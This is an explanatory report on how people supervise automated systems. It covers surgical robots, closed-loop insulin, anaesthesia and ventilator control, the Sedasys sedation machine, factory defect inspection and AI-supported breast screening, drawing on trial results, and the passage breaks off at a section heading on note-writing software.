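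Eight successes in a row are still compatible with a fairly high failure rate. A robot with a true success rate of p succeeds eight times in a row with probability p^8, which is about 5% when p is 69%. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is therefore 69%. The more common two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one, and its lower limit is 63%.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lowest success rate at 95% confidence (one-sided) |
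|---|---|
| 8 | 69% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even 99% would be low for a routine operation. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. Researchers would need about 1,000 robot operations in a row without this injury to show, with the same confidence, that the robot causes it no more often than surgeons do.

These limits also apply only to cases like those in the test, not to a bleeding patient whose tissue moves with each breath or whose artery crosses the duct. Kim and colleagues used red dye to imitate blood in one demonstration, and the robot still performed well. But dye on the surface doesn't well up and hide a vessel as real bleeding can.

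### Operations on living animals

The closest a learned system has yet come to real surgery is a test on four live rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 usable attempts at removing the appendix from four other rabbits. They used these recordings to train a policy for two robot arms. One arm lifted the appendix, and the other cut through it with electric current.

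For each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase came next. The surgeon could take control back at any time. The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, the robot's left arm was in an awkward position at the handover, so a safety program stopped it before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. With so few animals, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

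The surgeon had to choose the phase because the software couldn't do it reliably. A program that estimated the phase from the video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In an earlier simulation, using an automatic estimate instead of the correct phase cut the success rate from 81% to 25%.

Yee and colleagues also found in the simulation that a policy can imitate surgeons more closely and still be less safe. They compared 31 designs. As they let more of the image-processing network change during training, the policy's predictions came slightly closer to the surgeon's recorded movements, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Someone who approved the design with the smallest prediction error could therefore have chosen one of the most dangerous.

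In other recent animal tests, robots had narrower jobs. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot held the camera in a living pig and followed the surgeon's instruments, and the surgeon could also steer the camera by hand. *Autonomous Precision Milling of Biological Structures* (2026) describes a robot, tested in living mice, that checks whether it has cut through at each point and whether the piece is ready to come free, which a fixed milling plan can't do.

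The table shows how much people contributed to each of the main experiments.

| Experiment | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, bowel in 4 living pigs | Marked the bowel and chose a stitching plan | 66% of stitches right at the first attempt |
| SRT-H, 8 pig gallbladders outside the body | Dissected the tissue, loaded clips and changed instruments | 8 of 8 completed |
| Kilmer and colleagues, 8 gel kidneys | Checked each updated plan | 8 of 8 with no tumour at the edge |
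| Yee and colleagues, 4 living rabbits | Placed the instruments and chose each phase | 3 of 4 completed |

### What a supervising surgeon needs to see

A live picture shows the surgeon what the robot is doing, but often too late to prevent a mistake. Yee and colleagues limited their instruments to 50 millimetres a second, less than half the surgeon's top speed in the recordings. At that limit, an instrument still travels 25 millimetres in half a second. The surgeon therefore needs to see the next movement before it begins, for instance as a line drawn on the picture.

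SRT-H already generates its next step in words, which a screen could display. This would help the surgeon catch a wrong choice of step, but not a wrong movement. When the clip applier moved towards both tubes, the instruction might have been correct. To catch both kinds of error, a surgeon would need to see the predicted path as well as the words.

The display should also show how uncertain the robot's estimates are. In 16 tests at different stages of cutting, the kidney robot misplaced the centre of the tumour by an average of 2.1 millimetres, about a third of the planned margin. If the screen showed the edge of the hidden tumour as a single sharp line, the surgeon could easily trust it too much. *The robotic PIANO* recommends asking whether an interface hides the machine's state, force, uncertainty or failures. Four studies in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous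 surgical assistants, identified communication between surgeon and robot as a challenge.

Good information helps only if the surgeon is paying attention and can take over in time. People often find this difficult when they supervise a machine that usually works.

### When the robot should stop and ask

The clearest time for a robot to ask for approval is just before it does something irreversible. In a gallbladder removal, it could stop after placing the third clip on each tube and wait for the surgeon to approve the cut. The surgeon would need to approve only two cuts per operation, and waiting a few seconds before each would do little harm.

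More frequent approvals can harm the patient. Surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply while they remove a tumour, and leaving the clamp on too long damages the kidney. The kidney robot made almost ten cuts per tumour. If a surgeon spent 30 seconds checking a new plan before each cut, the kidney would go nearly five more minutes without blood flow.

A robot should also stop when a measurement goes outside a set limit. Yee and colleagues' robot would abort if an instrument shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point. The shaft never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres while the policy controlled the robot. All the readings above 5 millimetres that day came while a person was teleoperating the arms.

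Deciding what to do is harder when the situation merely looks unfamiliar. Before each handover, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' position with the range in the training recordings. In two of the three successful operations, the surgeon went ahead with only four of the six within range. A stricter rule would have prevented those two successes, but a looser one might eventually let the robot start from a position it can't handle.

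Another option is to have the software estimate its own uncertainty. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a version of STAR that shifts control between surgeon and robot according to the robot's confidence. However, software can be wrong without reporting any uncertainty. When Yee and colleagues tested their robot on dead rabbits, the phase program typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds because the images differed from its training images.

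Having the robot ask the surgeon about every possible mistake wouldn't work either. SRT-H sets its correction flag 20 times a minute. At 95% accuracy, it would be wrong about once a minute, and a surgeon would soon tire of responding to every flag. It would make more sense for the robot to try correcting a small error itself and ask for help if two or three attempts fail.

Some designs add a separate check on the learned policy's commands. *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety controller that sits between the policy and the robot and passes on only the commands it classifies as safe. In the rabbit operations, the policy could switch on the cutting current only if its signal was strong enough and repeated, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock allowed it. These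 five checks can prevent the robot from burning tissue with open jaws. But all five would pass if the jaws had closed on the wrong structure, and only someone who recognises the anatomy could catch that mistake.

### Stopping in the middle of a cut

Stopping a factory robot usually removes the danger, but stopping a surgical robot can leave the patient in more danger than before, depending on what it was doing. Radiosurgery is the simplest case, because staff can switch off the beam and deliver the rest of the dose later. A bone mill can withdraw its cutter and leave a half-finished surface that won't change, but a waterjet leaves tissue that may keep bleeding.

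Stopping a surgical robot partway through a step can harm soft tissue. If the arms freeze while gripping the bowel, the patient's next breath may tear it. If they go limp, they may drop a vessel that they were holding closed. A hot instrument can keep burning tissue after its current is off. A safe stop therefore takes several actions in order. The robot should first switch off the current, then move the hot tip away from the tissue. It should keep hold of anything that would bleed if released, but yield when the patient moves. The camera should stay on, because the surgeon can't take over without a view.

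If a surgical robot has cut halfway through an artery, finishing the cut may be safest, provided the clips on either side are secure. If they aren't, someone needs to clamp the vessel immediately. Engineers have to decide before the operation what the robot should do in each case, because a single stop button triggers the same response in both.

The surgeon also needs room to work. During the humanoid robot's operations on pigs, Liang and colleagues could move one robot arm aside and place clips by hand without disconnecting the whole system. *The robotic PIANO* adds that a capable machine is still unsafe if it isn't clear who has the right to override it or recover from a failure.

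*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports an unplanned stop while a veterinarian was removing a pig's gallbladder by teleoperation. The robot stopped sending information about its position, and the team had to restart the software, which took 3.7 minutes of the 32.5-minute robotic part of the operation. A failure that long could be fatal if the robot were holding a bleeding vessel closed and nobody at the table was ready to take over.

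## Medical machines that adjust treatment by themselves

Under closed-loop control, an insulin pump adjusts the dose by itself, sometimes every five minutes, day and night. Nobody could approve every change in advance, the way a surgeon can approve a robot's cut, so people choose the settings and step in when an alarm sounds. Similar machines can control anaesthesia or adjust a ventilator.

### How an insulin pump calculates a dose

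People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose in the blood. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every few minutes. A program uses the recent readings and the insulin already in the body to predict glucose levels, and an insulin pump then raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. With most systems, the wearer still has to enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal, because food usually raises glucose faster than insulin can lower it.

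In a simplified example of a correction dose, the sensor reads 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose by 50. The person needs (180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units. But 0.6 units from an earlier dose are still active, so the pump delivers 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 units. If it delivered all 1.4, the two doses together would lower glucose to 80.

Suppose the sensor reads 250 when the real value is still 180. The pump calculates a dose of 2.2 units, which would lower real glucose to 40. At that level a person may become confused, have a seizure or pass out. Manufacturers therefore limit what a pump can do by itself, for example by capping each dose or having the pump deliver only part of a calculated correction. The table shows the effect of a 60% limit.

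| Sensor reading (real value 180) | Limit | Dose | Real glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | None | 0.8 units | 110 |
| 250 | None | 2.2 units | 40 |
| 250 | 60% of the calculated dose | 1.3 units | About 84 |

The limit mainly delays the harm. If the sensor keeps reading 70 too high, it will show 154 when real glucose is 84, and a pump that keeps correcting towards 110 will eventually bring real glucose down to 40. The pump's low-glucose alarm won't sound, because it relies on the same sensor. The wearer has to notice symptoms such as shaking and sweating, or do a finger-prick test.

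Sensors can also read too low, for instance when someone sleeps on one. The pump then cuts insulin unnecessarily. This is usually less urgent because glucose takes longer to rise to a dangerous level.

### What trials of insulin systems found

Researchers usually judge automated insulin systems by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, includes a trial of 102 children aged two to five. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with an automated system and barely changed with standard care. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day. Both groups had glucose sensors, so the gain probably came from the automation.

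The gain looks even larger in type 2 diabetes, where the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found that automated delivery increased time in the target blood sugar range by 22 percentage points, or over five hours a day.

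*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully automated system, with no meal entries, for 20 days and ordinary insulin treatment for another 20. Their blood sugar was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% of the time with ordinary treatment. During ordinary treatment they wore a sensor whose readings they couldn't see, so part of the gain could have come from the sensor rather than the automated dosing.

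The systems seem to work best at night. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of one widely used program, with 624 patients, and found the largest gain, about 18 points, overnight. This makes sense because a sleeping person isn't eating and can't make corrections.

*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, published in December 2025, reports on a six-month trial at 32 centres with participants aged 2 to 80. Among those who started with better glucose control, automation cut the time their glucose was below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or about 70 minutes a day. Among those who started with worse control, it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over two to three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. It is harder to show that automation prevents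 severe lows, in which a person's blood glucose falls so far that they need someone else's help.

Severe lows occurred at a rate of 1.82 per 100 patient-years in the automated group, or roughly one event among its 129 people in six months. A trial would need to be far larger to show a difference in such a rare event. The dialysis trial also had one severe low during the automated period, while the program wasn't running. A system that improves average control can still leave its wearer at risk when it stops running, especially if the wearer doesn't notice.

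### Closed-loop anaesthesia

An anaesthetist has to keep a patient unconscious, control the body's response to pain and often relax the muscles. AsisTIVA, a Japanese system, adjusts a separate drug for each: propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium.

For propofol, the system uses a forehead sensor that converts brain activity into a number called the bispectral index, which falls as the patient becomes more deeply unconscious. While the patient is falling asleep, the software records how the index changes with the estimated drug concentration. It fits a curve to these values and calculates the concentration that should hold this patient at an index of 45.

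No pain monitor is in wide use, so the software works out the dose of the painkiller remifentanil from how much the drug reduces the patient's need for propofol. For rocuronium, a monitor stimulates a nerve four times and counts the muscle's responses, and the system aims for one response.

*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of 120 surgical patients in Japan. An automated system adjusted the three drugs for one group, and an anaesthetist adjusted them by hand for the other. Unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of the operation with the system and 65% with manual control. The researchers aimed to show only that the system was no worse, partly to avoid making anaesthetists anxious about their jobs.

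The 22-point gap probably overstates the benefit to patients. Nagata and colleagues treated any muscle response count other than one as a failure, although they acknowledge that many operations don't need such steady relaxation. Patients in both groups took about the same time to wake up, and none had a serious adverse event.

The software in the trial kept the propofol concentration at or above a set minimum so that nobody would wake up during surgery. One patient was already at this safety limit and still spent much of the operation more deeply unconscious than intended. A lower limit would have suited this patient but given less protection to someone whose brain sensor gave wrong readings.

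Other trials have also found that machines hold the depth of anaesthesia more steadily. *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*, a summary from the American patient safety foundation APSF, covers a pooled analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients, in which automation increased the time close to the target index by 17.6%. But automation showed no benefit in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial in burn surgery. Patients were at the target depth for 37% of the time with automatic painkiller dosing and 43% with standard practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

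Controlling a measurement better may not improve a patient's recovery. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a review from July 2026, found that machines that give drugs to raise blood pressure kept it on target for longer during surgery. It found no significant difference in adverse events or time in intensive care, though the trials were few and small.

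### Ventilators that adjust themselves

Staff normally set the size and rate of a ventilator's breaths, the share of oxygen in the air, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated mode on some intensive care ventilators, adjusts all four using readings from a clip that measures oxygen in the blood and a sensor that measures carbon dioxide in exhaled air.

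Nurses or doctors choose the target ranges and can override the ventilator at any time. They also limit its adjustments. Under the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, the ventilator can't deliver less than 30% oxygen or set the pressure between breaths outside 5 to 12 centimetres of water. It can also test whether a patient is ready to breathe with less help, and restore support if the patient struggles. Clinicians still decide when to remove the breathing tube.

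Small trials had given reason to hope that automated ventilation would help patients recover sooner. In *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, Goossen, Schultz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 51 randomised trials of six automated modes. They concluded that the machines chose settings at least as well as staff did. Several trials also reported that patients came off the ventilator sooner, but the largest had only 306 patients, and five trials involved more than one hospital.

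A much larger trial, ACTiVE, found no such benefit. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports on 1,201 patients in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units. Over 28 days, patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, not a clear difference. About 37% of patients in each group died within 28 days, according to *ACTiVE*, a review on the critical care website The Bottom Line. Survivors spent slightly longer on the ventilator with automation (3.3 days against 2.6), though this could be due to chance.

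Some of the other results favoured the machine. Severe oxygen shortage affected 16.0% of the automated group and 21.1% of the conventional group, but the difference wasn't significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The automated group also had better ventilation by the trial's own scoring, which used data from only 13% of patients.

The conventional group in ACTiVE received very good care from staff who followed a detailed protocol. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might help more where skilled staff are scarce. That is plausible, but such hospitals may also have fewer people who can recognise when a sensor gives a wrong reading. ACTiVE excluded patients whose blood oxygen readings would be unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide.

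### Does automation save staff time?

Automated ventilation reduces how often staff have to adjust the machine. Van Haren, Nabben and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation in postoperative cardiac surgery*, studied 220 patients for up to three hours after heart surgery. Staff changed the ventilation settings 0.7 times an hour with automation and 1.9 times without it. They intervened to deal with alarms 2.0 times an hour with automation and 2.8 times without it. Nurses rated the automated mode 8 out of 10 and the conventional one 7.

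This comes to about two fewer interventions an hour. If each takes a minute, a nurse gains two minutes an hour, which is useful but not enough to look after another patient. Goossen and colleagues found that no trial had studied workload in enough detail to show the overall effect on staff.

The heart surgery trial recorded about as many critical alarms with automation (5.6 an hour) as without it (5.7). *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024) found more alarms with automation. This study compared three hours of each method in 53 intensive care patients and counted only alarms related to oxygen, which may explain the different result. Staff made fewer adjustments with automation, but patients didn't spend more time in the best oxygen zone.

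### Who responds to an alarm

The person who has to respond to an alarm may be an expert at the bedside or a patient who has just woken up.

| Machine | Who supervises | What reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | The wearer, or a parent | Glucose readings; alarms for high or low glucose, a lost sensor signal or a blocked tube |
| Anaesthesia system | An anaesthetist who watches throughout | Brain activity, blood pressure, heart rate and muscle response; alarms from the monitors and drug pumps |
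| Ventilator | Nurses and doctors, often with other patients to care for | Oxygen and carbon dioxide readings, current settings, and alarms |

Intensive care staff hear so many alarms that they may react late, turn the volume down or switch an alarm off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (August 2026) cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day, more than 80% of which need no action. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every 53 seconds, and fewer than one in five would need a response.

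Alarm counts vary widely. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on an alarm fatigue questionnaire, cites 100 to 400 alarms per bed per day, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987. These figures come from earlier studies, which may have used different equipment and alarm settings.

Estimates of false alarms vary even more, partly because an alarm can be correct and still need no action. A patient's oxygen may really dip below the limit for a few seconds and recover without help. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* reports that 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% false. This is compatible with the figure of fewer than 23% in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* for actionable alarms, which require someone to intervene within a certain time to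 prevent or reverse a decline.

Hospitals can prevent many unnecessary alarms by adding a short delay, so that a brief dip doesn't set one off. But with a 15-second delay, staff learn of a real emergency 15 seconds later. A closed-loop machine could in principle avoid this compromise by correcting small deviations itself and alerting staff only when its correction fails. The ventilator trials suggest that current designs don't achieve this.

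### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine for sedating people during a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed it so that a doctor and nurse could give propofol without an anaesthetist. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing, and it has no antidote. Its American label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it.

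The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how Sedasys worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine gave a first dose over three minutes before continuing at that rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also checked whether the patient was responsive by playing a sound and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. Clinicians had to wait three minutes between rate increases, and the machine restricted increases according to the patient's responses.

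If blood oxygen fell to 92%, Sedasys sounded a yellow alarm and paused the propofol, then resumed it at a lower rate once oxygen recovered. If oxygen fell very low or breathing stopped, it sounded a red alarm and stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine could therefore reduce the dose by itself, but only a person could raise it. Staff could also press a button to give an extra dose during a red alarm, which the machine warned against but didn't prevent.

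In the main trial, eight American centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedatives, which a nurse gave under the doctor's direction. During colonoscopies, 5% of the Sedasys group and 15% of the other group had a spell of low oxygen. The Sedasys patients recovered in 2.7 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for the other group. But 12 patients on Sedasys (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five in the other group (1.0%), though this difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the alternative anaesthetists cared about most.

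In 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval, with conditions, of Sedasys, a computer-assisted system for propofol sedation. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported that the agency refused approval in 2010, citing safety, and that the manufacturer, Ethicon Endo-Surgery, appealed. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal, according to Becker's ASC's *J&J’s Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System*. Canada and Europe approved the machine in 2010.

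The FDA finally approved Sedasys in May 2013, for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. The person managing the sedation needed special training and couldn't help with the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available.

To get that last condition removed, the company would have had to pass two more studies. One would follow 866 patients to see whether staff responded to alarms, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the condition in place. The other would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. The FDA expected staff to respond to every alarm, which is a demanding standard given how staff respond to alarms in intensive care. One person watching one patient is much more likely to meet it.

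The anaesthesiologists' society argued that a machine couldn't match a trained professional's care and diligence, according to *Case study* from NCSES, a US government statistics agency. The society's members also stood to lose fees, but the risk was real. A nurse anaesthetist said in AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* that some clinics wanted to use Sedasys in place of an anaesthesia provider, against its label. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reported that the society dropped its campaign once the FDA had limited the machine to routine procedures.

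Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and the company withdrew it in March 2016. It cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider, but clinics often didn't receive the saving. Insurers typically paid clinics a fixed sum for the procedure, including drugs and equipment, and paid the anaesthesia provider separately. A clinic that switched to Sedasys saved the insurer that separate fee but had to pay for the machine's supplies out of its fixed sum. The machine cost up to $200,000, and the FDA's conditions ruled out many patients.

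In May 2015, Ethicon also had to recall Sedasys because disinfecting methods not covered by the machine's instructions were damaging the plastic of the control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. The company denied that safety was a reason for the withdrawal. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California had already limited Sedasys to patients who were hard to sedate by other methods, because of the cost of supplies and the longer set-up. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle had used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and more satisfied patients. Virginia Mason's head of gastroenterology told AORN that the company had described the decision to withdraw the machine as purely economic.

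## Automated inspection, image reading and note-writing checked by a person

Factories use machines to pick out faulty goods, screening programmes use them to help read breast X-rays, and clinics use them to write up patients' visits. Unlike an insulin pump, which changes the dose before anyone has looked at its calculation, these machines produce a judgement or a draft that a person then accepts, corrects or rejects. They can save time by making each check faster or by letting people skip some checks. Skipping checks is riskier, because nobody is looking for errors in the unchecked work.

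### How a camera rejects a part

In factory inspection, a camera photographs each part and software gives the image a defect score. Some systems calculate the score from measurements, such as how far a component has shifted on a circuit board. Others store descriptions of small patches from images of good parts, and score a new image by how much its patches differ from the closest stored ones. If the score is above a threshold, the line diverts the part, often for a person to recheck.

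Engineers have to choose the threshold. Lowering it reduces escapes, which are bad parts passed as good, but increases false rejects, which are good parts marked bad.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 parts, of which 50 are defective. The camera catches 98% of the defective parts (49) and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 good ones (199), so an inspector rechecks 248 parts. The inspector confirms 95% of the 49 defective parts and clears 90% of the 199 good ones.

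| Result | Camera alone | Camera and second look |
|---|---|---|
| Parts a person checks | 0 | 248 |
| Good parts scrapped | 199 | About 20 |
| Escapes | 1 | 3 or 4 |

The second look saves about 179 good parts but more than triples the escapes. Because the inspector sees only the parts the camera flagged, the second look can add escapes but can't remove any. Leaving wages aside, it pays for itself if an escape costs less than about 73 times as much as a good part (179 ÷ 2.45). That might be true for bottle caps but probably isn't for brake parts.

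Nearly all the time saved over inspecting every part by eye comes from skipping checks. At ten seconds a part, an inspector needs about 41 minutes for 248 parts and nearly 28 hours for 10,000. The plant saves about 27 hours because nobody looks at the other 9,752 parts, one of which is defective.

This trade-off can still be worthwhile, because people miss defects too. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) cites an estimate that inspection by eye accounts for nearly a third of non-conformances, or failures to meet requirements, in regulated production. It points to fatigue and differences in judgement between inspectors.

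### When nearly every flag is false

In the example, one flag in five is a real defect, but on some lines the share is far lower. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, studied circuit-board inspection records in which about 99% of the camera's flags were false. An inspector on such a line has to clear about 99 good solder joints for every bad one.

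A plant can put a second program between the camera and the inspector to clear some of the false flags. Pfab and Rothering tested several such filters, requiring each to remove at least 40% of the false flags and let through no more than 1% of the real defects.

They trained the filters on the older half of the records, holding back a random fifth of that half for testing. Two filters met both targets on average. They then ran these two on the newer half, over five successive periods, as if the plant had installed them. Both filters let through far too many defects in every period, between 5% and 15% on average.

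The random test had been too easy, because its boards came from the same weeks as the training boards. Production later changed, and the filters' thresholds no longer suited it. The filters still removed 40% to 78% of the false flags, so a manager who watched only the inspectors' workload would have thought the project a success. Overall accuracy would have been no better a guide, since a program that declared every flag false was 99.2% accurate but caught no defects.

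Pfab and Rothering worked with recorded data, but they point out a problem that would be worse on a live line. To find out whether a filter is still working, the plant needs people to check the flags it clears, which is the work the filter was meant to save. Spot checks can easily miss real defects. If a filter clears 6,445 flags and ten of them are real defects, an inspector who rechecks a random 5% of the flags, about 322, has only a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95^10).

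Other filters have produced better figures. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) describes a semiconductor inspection system with a separate stage for rejecting false alarms. The system was 97.88% accurate overall. Of the units that its last stage accepted as good, 1.8% were defective, which may be too many for an expensive chip. According to the paper, aggressive filtering can also dismiss real defects as false alarms.

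Plants can also use the inspector's second look to correct the inspection software. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes software that stores examples of normal parts. When a quality engineer marks a flagged image as normal or defective, the software immediately edits the stored examples, without retraining. In the demonstration, one short session removed a false alarm on images the engineer hadn't reviewed, while real defects stayed flagged. However, the engineer's mistakes can do more harm than in an ordinary second look, because wrongly marking a defective part as normal could cause the software to pass similar parts too.

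### One radiologist or two

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every woman's X-rays independently, because one reader can easily miss a small cancer. Even with two readers, screening in Germany caught about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest, called interval cancers, were found between screening appointments. Radiologists are also in short supply, and most of the images they read are normal.

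The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. The software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images for the radiologists to consider.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. Reading 100 examinations twice takes 200 readings, while reading 90 once and ten twice takes 110, or 45% fewer. The trial reported a 44% reduction in workload, so skipped second readings can account for almost all of it.

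*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

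| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. Interval cancers were 12% less common, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly meets the target, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless described the 12% as a reduction.

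The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred. Radiologists would presumably have found some of the other 1.2 at the next appointment, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those would be a drawback of screening. The expert panel takes the optimistic view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

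MASAI is still the best evidence for any arrangement in which people check a machine's judgement. It followed women for two years after the second reading was skipped, and they appear to have been no worse off.

### Screening in everyday use

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the software. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first judged these images without help, and if the verdict was normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area.

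Examinations read with AI led to 6.7 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women had to return for further tests. The safety net appeared 2,233 times in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer.

This evidence is weaker than MASAI's. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported gain depends on whether the correction is right. They tested it in several ways and got similar results. Vara, the company that makes the software, employed some of the researchers.

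Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those with no tag, and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. The 16-second median doesn't show that the tag saved time, because normal images are probably quicker to read anyway and the study couldn't time radiologists who weren't using the AI viewer.

It is also unclear whether those 16 seconds were a faster check or a careless one. Radiologists sent about 5% of the examinations tagged as normal for discussion with colleagues, whether or not they had used the AI viewer, which suggests that they weren't simply accepting the tag. However, they found cancer in 20 of 154,891 such examinations with the viewer and 25 of 107,164 without it, or 1.3 and 2.3 per 10,000. At the higher rate, they would have found about 16 more cancers in the AI group. The numbers are small and the study didn't use random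 assignment, so the difference may mean nothing, but it is also what one would expect if the tag made some readers a little less careful. Even if 16 cancers were missed, that would be far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues also used existing records to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, about 15% fewer women would have had to return for tests, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The results can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, and follow-up on interval cancers was not yet available.

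As in a factory, the amount of work that screening software saves depends largely on where a programme sets its threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists workload reductions from about 38% in one British region to 63% in a Danish simulation, and does not average them, because the saving is "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". A programme can save more by sending more images to one reader or to none, but it then needs new evidence on missed cancers, because MASAI's results apply only to the threshold that MASAI used.

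### Software that writes the doctor's notes

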